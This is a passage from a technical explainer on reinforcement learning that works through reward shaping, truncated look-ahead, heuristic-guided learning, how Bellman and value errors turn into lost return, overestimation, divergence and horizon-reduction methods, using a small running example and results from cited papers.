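A designer who knows V* has already solved the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) tries to avoid this circularity by using the learner's current value estimate as the potential. A rough guess at V* is another option. For a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result.

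A good potential does not shorten the horizon by itself. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potential. Shaping with a good potential is therefore equivalent to starting from a better guess, and if γ stays the same, the learner still optimises for the whole return.

### Imperfect guides and partial look-ahead

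To benefit from a good value estimate, a developer also has to make the learner look less far ahead. How far it should look depends on how accurate the estimate is. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) studied a learner that maximises its rewards over k steps plus a given estimate of the value of the state it then reaches. With k = 1, the learner acts greedily on the estimate, and with unlimited k, it does ordinary reinforcement learning.

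Suppose the estimate differs from V* by ε. Sun and colleagues constructed a problem in which greedy choice loses on the order of γε/(1 − γ), and proved that a k-step learner loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). Ignoring constants, when γ = 0.9 the factor multiplying ε is 9 for greedy choice, about 1.4 for five steps and about 0.5 for ten.

In S, a one-step learner goes left if its estimate for T is below 1.11, an error of more than 7.9. A two-step learner uses its estimate for U instead, which would have to be off by about 8.8 for it to make the same mistake. A three-step learner includes the reward of 10 directly, so it needs no estimate.

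Sun and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called THOR and gave it value estimates learned from expert demonstrations. On tasks with continuous states and actions, THOR learned significantly better policies than a method that uses the same kind of estimate greedily, and it could need far less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Looking further ahead helps in this result because a value estimate accounts for the rewards after step k. Without that estimate, looking further ahead can lead to a worse choice. Farquhar and colleagues devised a small problem in which an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path at the start and cannot influence the remaining steps. An agent that counts only the next reward takes the upper path and ends with a return of 91, while one that counts the next two rewards takes the lower path and ends with −91.

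Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and 0, 9 and −100 on the lower one would have this effect. The upper path has the higher total after one step, 1 to 0, but the lower total after two, −9 to 9. An agent that counts all three rewards takes the upper path, as does one that counts the first two and adds the correct value of the state it has reached. Optimising over the full horizon is never worse than optimising over part of it, but lengthening a horizon that still falls short of the full one can lower the return.

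Longer look-ahead has another drawback in algorithms that change the policy gradually. If a learner moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy, one-step improvement never makes the policy worse. But multi-step improvement can make it worse unless the learner moves far enough, even when all values are exact, according to *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

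Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off after k steps. Their learner receives a guess h(s) at V*, which they call a heuristic, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ in TD(λ)). It then solves a modified problem:

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)   discount factor: λγ

With λ = 1 this is the original problem, while with λ = 0 the learner looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. If h equals V*, going right in S is worth 8.1 at every λ. If h is wrong, a lower λ makes the problem easier to learn but biases the solution towards the errors in h. Adding the same constant to h in every state doesn't change the choice, which depends only on how h differs between states.

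A one-step learner also has to choose well in every state it passes through. Cheng and colleagues warn that, with λ = 0, an algorithm that maximises the modified return only from the starting state would learn a good first action and nothing else. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns values for all the states it visits.

A policy's values can make a better heuristic than those of a policy with a higher return. Cheng and colleagues compared two heuristics on a ten-state chain where the best policy always moves right. One used the values of a short-sighted policy, and the other used the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy had the lower return from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as V* does. With λ = 0.5, the learner found the best policy when it used the random policy's values, but not when it used the short-sighted policy's.

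Errors that make h too low are also less harmful than errors that make it too high. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if, in every state s, the best action's reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least h(s). The exact values of any policy have this property. With an improvable heuristic, only underestimates along the best policy's path can mislead a learner that solves the modified problem perfectly. If h is not improvable, a state with an inflated value can lead the learner off that path.

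In simulated robot tasks, heuristics sped up learning considerably, most clearly in a reaching task with sparse rewards, where the standard algorithm made little progress. Adding potential-based shaping to that algorithm without lowering the discount factor worked even worse than using the plain reward. Heuristics gave little benefit for one running robot and may have worsened the final policy for a swimming one. The best setting for a hopping robot kept λ near 0.95, far from one-step learning. If γ were 0.99, lowering the discount factor to λγ would reduce the effective horizon, commonly measured as 1/(1 − discount factor), from 100 steps to about 17.

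### Greedy choice on a random policy's values

The chain example is less unusual than it seems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked how often choosing each action greedily from the values of a completely random policy is already optimal. They collected 155 tasks without randomness, each lasting between 10 and 200 steps. Most were shortened Atari and Procgen video games, and the rest were small grid worlds. They listed every state in each task, up to tens of millions, to calculate the values exactly. They also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on every task for five million steps.

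| Greedy choice on the random policy's Q | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| Not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

Choosing greedily was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 77 per cent of those and 29 per cent of the others.

A random policy's values rank actions correctly when better actions also leave more ways to succeed by chance. For example, *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that in a five-cell corridor with one goal, a random walker's values never increase with distance from the goal. The ranking fails when a good outcome requires precise choices that a random policy seldom makes. Suppose T has n exits, only one of which leads to U. Under a random policy, going right in S then has a value of 8.1/n. This is 1.01 with eight exits, just above the value of 1 for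 going left, but 0.9 with nine, so a greedy agent would go left.

A correct ranking is not enough for learning either, because the learner has to estimate the values from experience. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how hard this is with a task's "effective horizon". An algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A possible actions at each step, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which this procedure succeeds at least half the time.

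In a task where only one sequence of 20 actions earns any reward, acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal. But with three actions per step, random play after the best first action earns the reward only about once in a billion attempts, and after any other first action it never does, so the effective horizon is close to the full 20 steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved this Freeway task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

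Across the tasks that PPO solved, predictions based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, higher than that of any earlier measure Laidlaw and colleagues tested. The effective horizon was worse at predicting how much reward shaping would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. An older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

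All these tasks were deterministic, so in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25 per cent chance at every step that the previous action would repeat. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return in more than half the tasks. In many of the rest, it reached that level after they applied the Bellman equation for Q* to those values a few times.

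In one class of problems, always choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy is optimal. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a language model that solves a mathematics problem token by token and receives a reward only if the final answer is right. The state is the text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state, and chance plays no part in what follows a token. A token's value under a random policy is then the probability that random writing after it ends in a correct answer, which is zero only if no correct continuation exists. As long as a correct answer is reachable, the token with the highest value keeps one reachable, so an agent that always takes that token finishes with a correct answer. The argument depends on all successes being worth the same. With rewards of 1 and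 10, as in S, an action that often leads to the small reward can have a higher value under a random policy than one that rarely leads to the large reward.

Random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so nobody could estimate these values by sampling. ROVER, the practical method from He and colleagues, instead derives its Q-values from the language model's own parameters and samples each token with probability proportional to an exponential function of its Q-value. On three sets of competition problems, it raised the share of correct first attempts by 8.2 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. ROVER starts from a model already trained to favor sensible tokens, so its success is only indirect evidence for the theorem.

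### From scores back to rewards

So far the rewards came first and the scores followed from them. The calculation also works in reverse. Take any table of scores M(s, a), whether a critic calculated them or a person made them up, and define the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is zero if the episode ends. Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for Q*, with M in its place. The equation has only one solution, so M is the optimal Q-function for the reward R. A learner that maximises M one step at a time and a learner that maximises the long-run sum of R have the same optimal policies, which is one reason to doubt that one-step training alone makes an agent short-sighted.

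With the Q-scores of the example, the formula returns the original rewards:

| Step | M | Discounted best M in the next state | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, going right | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |
| S, going left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| U | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If M is instead the list of raw rewards, a one-step learner goes left. The formula gives a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 for the step out of T and leaves the other rewards unchanged. A learner that looks ahead with γ = 0.9 also goes left, because this penalty cancels the discounted 10 from U and makes going right worth 0 in total. A long-horizon reward exists for every set of scores, but it may contain penalties that nobody intended.

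The formula is hard to use when there are many possible actions, because it requires finding the best score in the next state. This is easy with two actions, but a language model that writes a paragraph per step has too many possible paragraphs to score, and a robot with continuous motor settings has infinitely many actions.

The resulting reward must also be able to depend on the action itself, not only on the states before and after it. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and an overseer scores them 5 and 3 because one of them involves a lie. The formula subtracts the same amount from both scores, so the rewards also differ by 2, which would be impossible if the reward depended only on the states.

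M and R have the same optimal policies, but training with M is easier because the learner can treat each score as a complete evaluation of the current action. With R, the learner has to work out which earlier actions made later rewards possible.

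## How errors in a value estimate turn into bad decisions

A learner that treats each score as a complete evaluation of an action inherits any error in the score. When the scores come from a critic, small mismatches between neighbouring estimates can add up to a large error in the estimates. A greedy agent can then make the same slightly wrong choice at every step. The upper limits on how much return the agent can lose this way rise steeply as γ approaches 1.

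### From Bellman error to value error

The value error of an estimate is its difference from the true value, which a learner normally cannot calculate. The Bellman error is the estimate's difference from the Bellman target, which is the average, over possible outcomes, of the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A learner can at least sample the Bellman error, because each TD error is one sample of it.

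Suppose that no estimate of V* misses its target by more than δ, and let ε be the largest value error in any state. The target relies on estimates for the next states, which are off by at most ε, and discounting reduces this to γε. Every estimate is then within δ of a target that is itself within γε of the true value:

ε ≤ δ + γε, so ε ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) credits this result to a 1971 paper by Porteus. With γ = 0.9 the value error can be ten times the Bellman error, and with γ = 0.99 it can be a hundred times. The errors add up along the path from S. If every estimate is 1 higher than its target, V(U) is 11 instead of 10, V(T) is 10.9 instead of 9, and the score for going right in S is 10.81 instead of 8.1. The error in S is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and on an endless path it would approach 10.

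A critic with a small Bellman error can therefore still be badly wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this problem for critics that estimate the values of a fixed policy. They started from a simple identity:

Bellman error now = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

When successive value estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A critic whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has value errors of the same size, but its typical Bellman error is about 1. An average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

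Missing data makes the problem worse, because the bound requires a small Bellman error in every state that the policy can reach. Suppose a dataset contains a single transition, with no reward, from one state to another, both with a true value of 0. With γ = 0.9, estimates of 9 for the first state and 10 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on this dataset, and the data can't correct the 10 because it contains no transition out of the second state.

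Fujimoto and colleagues tested two ways of training a critic on simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts an estimate and its target together to close the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target still and moves only the estimate, as TD learning does. The critics had to estimate the values of an expert policy, either from that policy's own behaviour (on-policy data) or from a noisier policy's behaviour (off-policy data). These are the results for a humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

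| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Bellman residual minimisation | noisiest off-policy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | on-policy | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | noisiest off-policy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, one critic had a far smaller Bellman error than the other but six times the value error. Fitted Q-evaluation was the more accurate method on every off-policy dataset, for all five robots. Among critics trained by the same method and tested on on-policy data, however, a lower Bellman error did go with a lower value error.

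### From value error to lost return

Now suppose that an agent knows the rewards and where each action leads, and chooses greedily on an estimate of V* that is off by at most ε. Singh and Yee proved a limit on its loss by looking at the state where it loses most. Call that loss L, and suppose that the agent takes action b there although a is the best action. It does so because b looks at least as good. The estimates for the states after a may be too low by ε, and those for the states after b too high by ε, so b can be worse than a by up to 2γε. In the next state the agent loses at most L again, which one step of delay reduces to γL:

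L ≤ 2γε + γL, so L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

The limit on the loss is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99. If the agent chooses actions greedily from estimates of Q*, the errors in the scores are not multiplied by γ, so the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε for γ = 0.99. Singh and Yee interpret these limits as a loss of about twice the approximation error at every time step.

A two-state problem reaches the limit for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. In state 1, the agent receives a reward of 0 forever. In state 2, it can stay for a reward of −1.8 or move to state 1 for a reward of 0. Moving is better, so both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the critic's estimates are −1 for state 1 and +1 for state 2.

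| Action in state 2 | Reward | Discounted estimate of the next state | Score | True Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −1.8 | 0.9 × 1 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Move | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) | −0.9 | 0 |

The scores are tied, so a greedy agent may stay. Staying once reduces the return by 1.8 and brings the agent back to the same state with the same scores. An agent that stays forever loses 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18. A similar loss can occur without a tie. If the reward for staying were −1.79, staying would have the higher score and the loss would be 17.9.

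The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) combine the two results by substituting δ/(1 − γ) for ε. The loss is then at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800δ for γ = 0.99. This bound is looser than necessary, and Singh and Yee refer to tighter ones by Williams and Baird. The greedy action sets the Bellman target, so an estimate within δ of its target for V* is also within δ of its target for the greedy policy's own value. The estimate is therefore within δ/(1 − γ) of both values, so the loss, which is the difference between them, is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ. Much of the value error that can accompany a small Bellman error does not affect decisions. For example, an estimate that is 100 too high in every state still ranks the actions correctly.

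An agent that makes fewer decisions also has fewer chances to make a bad one. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that when an agent holds each action for d steps, the loss scales with γᵈ/(1 − γᵈ) instead of γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the factor falls from 99 to about 9.5. But this loss is measured against the best policy that also holds its actions, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

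An agent can lose very little return and still fail the task completely. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If the goal is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1, then with γ = 0.9 an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.005 in return.

### The action gap

Many errors do not affect the decision. The action gap of a state is the difference in Q* between its best action and the next best. If every score in the state is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest score. In S the gap is 7.1, so errors below 3.55 are harmless. In the two-state problem the gap is 1.8, and each score is off by 0.9, exactly half the gap, in opposite directions. Larger errors are also harmless if they affect all the actions alike, as TD-Gammon's mostly did.

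*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap between two actions' values makes a wrong choice more likely but less harmful. If scores are off by at most ε, a single wrong choice loses at most 2ε in value. A total loss near the limit therefore requires a gap close to 2ε in state after state, with errors that favour the wrong action each time.

Some researchers have tried to widen the gap artificially. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Bellman update to lower the values of inferior actions without changing which action is best, and reports much better performance from greedy policies. Widening the gap is risky before the estimates identify the best action. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) reports that a method of this kind slows the convergence of the values and has a larger bound on the loss unless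 the estimates identify the best action throughout training.

### Overestimation

The bounds allow errors in either direction, but Q-learning tends to produce errors that are too high. Its target contains the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one that the noise has raised. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias for n actions that are equally good. If the noise in each estimate is spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

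γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.6, even though the noise in each estimate averages zero. The bias disappears if the best action's true value is so far above the others that noise can never make another action look best.

Thrun and Schwartz then asked how accurate the estimates must be for an agent to find a goal with a reward of 1. The values have to rise along the path to the goal, but at the start of a path of L steps the next value is higher by only γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ. If the bias exceeds this difference, the agent can be expected to fail. Changing γ doesn't help much, because a low γ makes all distant values tiny and a γ close to 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal. For 60 steps and five equally good actions, no value of γ works unless ε is below 0.00943, less than 1 per cent of the reward. This is a pessimistic case, since in many games only a few moves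 are good and the bias is smaller. But in a simulated robot task with five actions, even their best method failed completely when γ was 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the return could never exceed 1.

Hado van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, showed that random rewards cause the same overestimation even when values are stored in a table instead of a neural network. He compared it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overrated the prize. His remedy is to keep two tables and train them on separate experiences. One table picks the action that looks best in the next state, and the other supplies the value of that action for the target. An action that looks good in the first table by luck is not especially likely to look good in the second. However, the target can be too low on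 average, because the first table sometimes picks an inferior action.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, also overestimated values in all 49 Atari games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the value estimates began to rise sharply. The overestimates could change the agent's choices because they were larger for some actions than for others, and bootstrapping passed these errors on to earlier states. Double DQN, the paper's adaptation of double Q-learning, raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human tester's, with random play counted as zero. Overestimation did not always harm play, since DQN played Pong optimally with values that were slightly too high.

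The second network in Double DQN is an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two value functions, each using the other in its training targets. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

### Divergence

When value estimates are stored in a table, each update changes only one of them. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so raising the estimate for one state can also raise the next state's estimate, which is used to compute the first state's target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The example has two states with estimated values w and 2w, where w is the only parameter. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct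 w is 0.

Suppose that the learner updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w and its current estimate is w, which gives

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 1/2, every update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8 per cent per update, so a w of 1 becomes about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate, so the gap between them keeps growing.

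Updates to the second state can stop this. Suppose the second state usually leads back to itself. When it does, its target with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is below its estimate of 2w, so the update lowers w. It takes more than two of these updates to outweigh one update of the first state. An on-policy agent visits the second state often enough for w to shrink to zero, but a learner that updates both states equally often still diverges.

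Sutton and Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". In this example, removing any one of them prevents divergence. With a table, the second state's estimate would stay fixed while the first approached its target. With Monte Carlo targets, the learner would use the actual return of zero. With on-policy data, the second state would get enough updates. The bounds on loss do not rule out divergence, because they take the size of the error as given. Singh and Yee acknowledged that there were few guarantees of reaching a small error with function approximation.

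DQN combines all three ingredients, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often it becomes unstable, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 games, with 336 settings per game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100. With plain Q-learning targets, 61 per cent of runs produced estimates outside that range. Estimates often rose above a million, but they usually came back down, and in no run did they grow without limit. Targets that used more actual rewards before bootstrapping made runs more stable. Larger networks made them less stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

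The most stable variants took their targets from a target network, a copy of the value network that the learner refreshes only occasionally, so the target doesn't move with each update. In the two-state example, this only slows the divergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several otherwise divergent algorithms with linear value functions converge if the learner changes how it refreshes the copy and penalises large parameters. For estimating the values of a fixed policy, *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) calls two other methods, gradient TD and emphatic TD, the most important solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns of the triad, and says modern DQN keeps it under control with target networks and the replay of stored experience.

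### Average errors instead of the largest one

All the bounds so far use the largest error in any state, even one that the agent almost never visits. This makes them hard to apply to neural networks, because training reduces the average error over the data and may leave a few large errors behind. The performance difference lemma suggests a less pessimistic calculation. Applied to a greedy policy g and the best policy, it gives

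V*(s₀) − V_g(s₀) = E_g[ Σ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Each term in brackets is the return lost through one choice, and the sum runs over the states that g visits. In the two-state problem every choice loses 1.8, and the sum is 18. An agent that makes a mistake of this size on 1 per cent of its steps, and chooses correctly on the others, loses about 0.18.

In papers published in 2003 and 2007, Rémi Munos derived error bounds for algorithms that improve a policy by repeatedly fitting a value function. His bounds replace the largest error with an average over the training data, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the states that policies may visit. If an agent spends half its time in a state that makes up 1 per cent of the data, errors in that state count 50 times as much for the agent as for the training average. If the data leave the state out, a small average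 error guarantees nothing about the agent's performance. The bounds are less sensitive to large errors in rare states, but they still contain powers of 1/(1 − γ) and so still grow with the horizon.

For one type of value function, weighting errors by how often the agent visits each state also makes the loss depend less on the horizon. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy (2005) studied critics that sort states into groups and give each group a single value. Let e be the smallest error such a critic can achieve. If the learner weights all states equally, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 4γe/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600e for γ = 0.99. If it weights states by how often the resulting policy visits them, the average loss over those states is at most 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e. TD(0) applies these weights automatically when the agent learns from its own behaviour.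 Van Roy left open whether the algorithm always converges, but if it does, the better bound applies, apart from a small allowance for exploration.

### Evaluators that do not bootstrap

An overseer who scores actions directly does not calculate one score from another, so a mistake about T does not automatically spread to S, and the scores cannot diverge the way w does. The limit δ/(1 − γ) on the value error does not apply, because the scores have no Bellman targets. The overseer may still make large errors about distant consequences, and human raters make characteristic errors of their own.

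The bound on lost return also applies to an overseer's scores, whether they come from a critic, a person or a language model, because Singh and Yee's proof relies only on the size of the errors and on the agent choosing the highest-scoring action. If the scores are within ε of Q*, a greedy agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in return. If they are wrong by less than half the action gap in every state, the agent acts optimally.

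Scores that are correct for an ordinary policy can still be far from Q*. An overseer who expects the agent to take the worthless exit from T 95 per cent of the time gives going right in S a score 7.7 below Q*, more than twice the error that the gap in S allows. A weaker guarantee still holds. If the scores are within ε of Q_π for some policy π, the greedy action is at most 2ε worse than following π at that step. By the performance difference lemma, the agent's return is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of π. An overseer who can accurately judge the consequences of a competent policy can therefore keep the agent from doing much worse than that policy, without knowing the best one.

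An agent that picks the action with the highest of several noisy scores will still tend to pick one that the overseer has overrated. Van Hasselt's argument for this does not depend on bootstrapping. The overestimation is milder, though, because the inflated score does not become part of the target for an earlier action.

A developer can still compare an overseer's scores with one another. Suppose an overseer estimating Q* gives 8.1 to going right in S, but only 2 to the highest-scoring action in the next state, T. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the move, the 2 in T implies a score of 1.8 in S. The scores differ by 6.3, so at least one of them is wrong, but the developer can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

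## Measured error build-up over long tasks, and ways to reduce it

The bounds on value error limit how large the error can become, but they don't predict how large it will be in practice. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured it in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. In these experiments, the errors of one-step TD learning grew with the length of the task, and more data and larger networks did little to reduce them.

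### The combination lock

The first test was a task called the combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state. The correct actions are random, so the agent has to memorise one for each state. With no discounting, the true value of a correct action is minus the number of steps left, which makes value errors easy to measure.

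Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One bootstrapped after every step and the other after 64 steps. In the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 bootstraps in the first version and about 64 in the second. Each version learned from the recordings that suited it best. For the 64-step version, these were runs of 64 actions that were either all correct or all wrong, so it avoided a common drawback of long targets.

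As the locks got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the other version's. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the goal. This fits Fujimoto and colleagues' finding that value error can be large even when Bellman error is small. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all, although the experiment can't rule out that some extreme setting would work.

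### A billion transitions

The second set of experiments used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agents learned from recordings of undirected activity, such as pressing buttons in arbitrary order. These recordings contained up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. To isolate the problem of long tasks, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact states instead of camera images and left out goals that the recordings did not prepare them for.

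The table gives percentage success rates with a billion transitions. The maze results come from one million training steps and the others from about five million.

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Imitation | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 96 |
| 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 71 |
| Giant maze | 5 | 82 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

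The first two columns use the same algorithm and network size. They differ in the number of actual rewards before the bootstrap, which was 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks.

More data did not have a comparable effect. On the 20-button puzzle, one-step TD succeeded 17 per cent of the time with a million transitions and 16 per cent with a billion. Nearly all of its successes came from one of the five test goals. A network with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, did better on some tasks but mastered none. Park and colleagues also tried transformers, larger batches, five times as much training and other changes, but none helped on every task.

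The eight-cube task seems to involve a different problem, because n-step targets made no difference there. The success rate of imitation, which uses no value estimates, rose from 0 to 27 per cent when the agent first chose a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues argue that the policy has a horizon problem of its own, even when the values are perfect. A robot with continuous motor settings can't compare the Q-values of all its actions, so it needs a policy network that maps each state and goal to a good action. This mapping gets more complicated as goals get further away. The best first step towards a distant exit in a maze, for example, depends on the whole layout. With subgoals, one network only has to choose where the robot should be some steps later, and another only has to choose the actions that get it there. Park and colleagues did not isolate this effect in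 a simple task like the lock, so the evidence for it comes from benchmark comparisons.

The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. An imitation policy proposes 32 subgoals, a critic trained on n-step SARSA targets picks the one with the highest value, and a second imitation policy acts to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Even so, SHARSA's success rate on the eight-cube task fell from 36 per cent with 100 million transitions to 21 per cent with a billion.

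### Longer targets and action chunks

An n-step target includes the rewards from whatever the recorded agent did next, even if it acted badly. Suppose the agent goes right from S and then takes the worthless exit from T. The two-step target for going right is 0, although its Q* value is 8.1. One-step Q-learning avoids this error if it correctly estimates the value of the best action in T.

The best n is therefore hard to know in advance. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, tested several values on the giant humanoid maze with 100 million recorded transitions. One-step TD never reached the goal. The success rate was 38.4 per cent with n = 4, 13.6 per cent with n = 16 and 6.1 per cent with n = 64. Park and colleagues got 82 per cent in the same maze with n = 50 and the same number of transitions. The two experiments differed in discount factor and training procedure,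 among other things.

Action chunks avoid the bias of n-step targets by having the critic score a whole chunk instead of a single action. A chunk is a sequence of h actions that the agent chooses together and carries out without reacting to what happens in between. In the example, the critic scores "right, then exit" at 0 and "right, then on to U" at 8.1, so the bad recording no longer lowers the score of the good plan. The target is the discounted sum of h actual rewards plus γʰ times the estimated value of the next chunk.

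According to Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, this changes the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5. These figures apply when all the errors are in the same direction. For random errors that average zero, Song and colleagues prove a smaller bound of σ/√(1 − γ²), where σ is the typical size of the error in one update. With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 7σ, and replacing γ with γ¹⁰ reduces it to about 2.3σ.

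The drawback of chunks is that the agent has to commit itself. If chance events matter, the best chunk can be worth less than the best policy that reacts at every step. Song and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both with a one-step critic that pays a penalty for departing from a separate chunked critic. The agent still chooses one action at a time. These are average success rates in per cent on nine groups of OGBench tasks:

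| Method | Manipulating objects | Navigating mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 38 | 49 |
| n-step TD | 35 | 24 |
| Action chunks | 57 | 8 |
| One-step TD guided by chunks | 76 | 35 |

In the mazes, plain one-step TD did better than all three alternatives in the table. Song and colleagues think that walking robots need to react quickly and that chunked policies for them are hard to learn. The chunked critic is then unreliable, and the penalty passes its errors to the one-step critic. The results also depend heavily on the penalty's weight, which may be hard to set for a new task.

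### Penalties that span many steps

Long-horizon Q-learning, proposed by Abraham and colleagues, keeps the one-step target and uses longer recordings only to check it. The check relies on a fact about Q*. Acting optimally from the start can't be worse, on average, than following some recorded actions and then acting optimally. This inequality gives two kinds of penalty, each applied only when the estimates violate it.

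The first kind raises estimates that are too low. Suppose the estimate for going right in S is 3, and in one recording the agent goes right, continues to U and collects the 10. The discounted return is 8.1, so the penalty raises the estimate. If the agent takes the worthless exit instead, the return of 0 doesn't violate the inequality, so the estimate doesn't change, whereas a two-step target would have pulled it towards 0.

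The second kind lowers estimates that are too high. If the estimate in U is 20, the path from S to U would be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. This is impossible if the best action in S is worth only 8.1, so the penalty pushes the estimate in U down.

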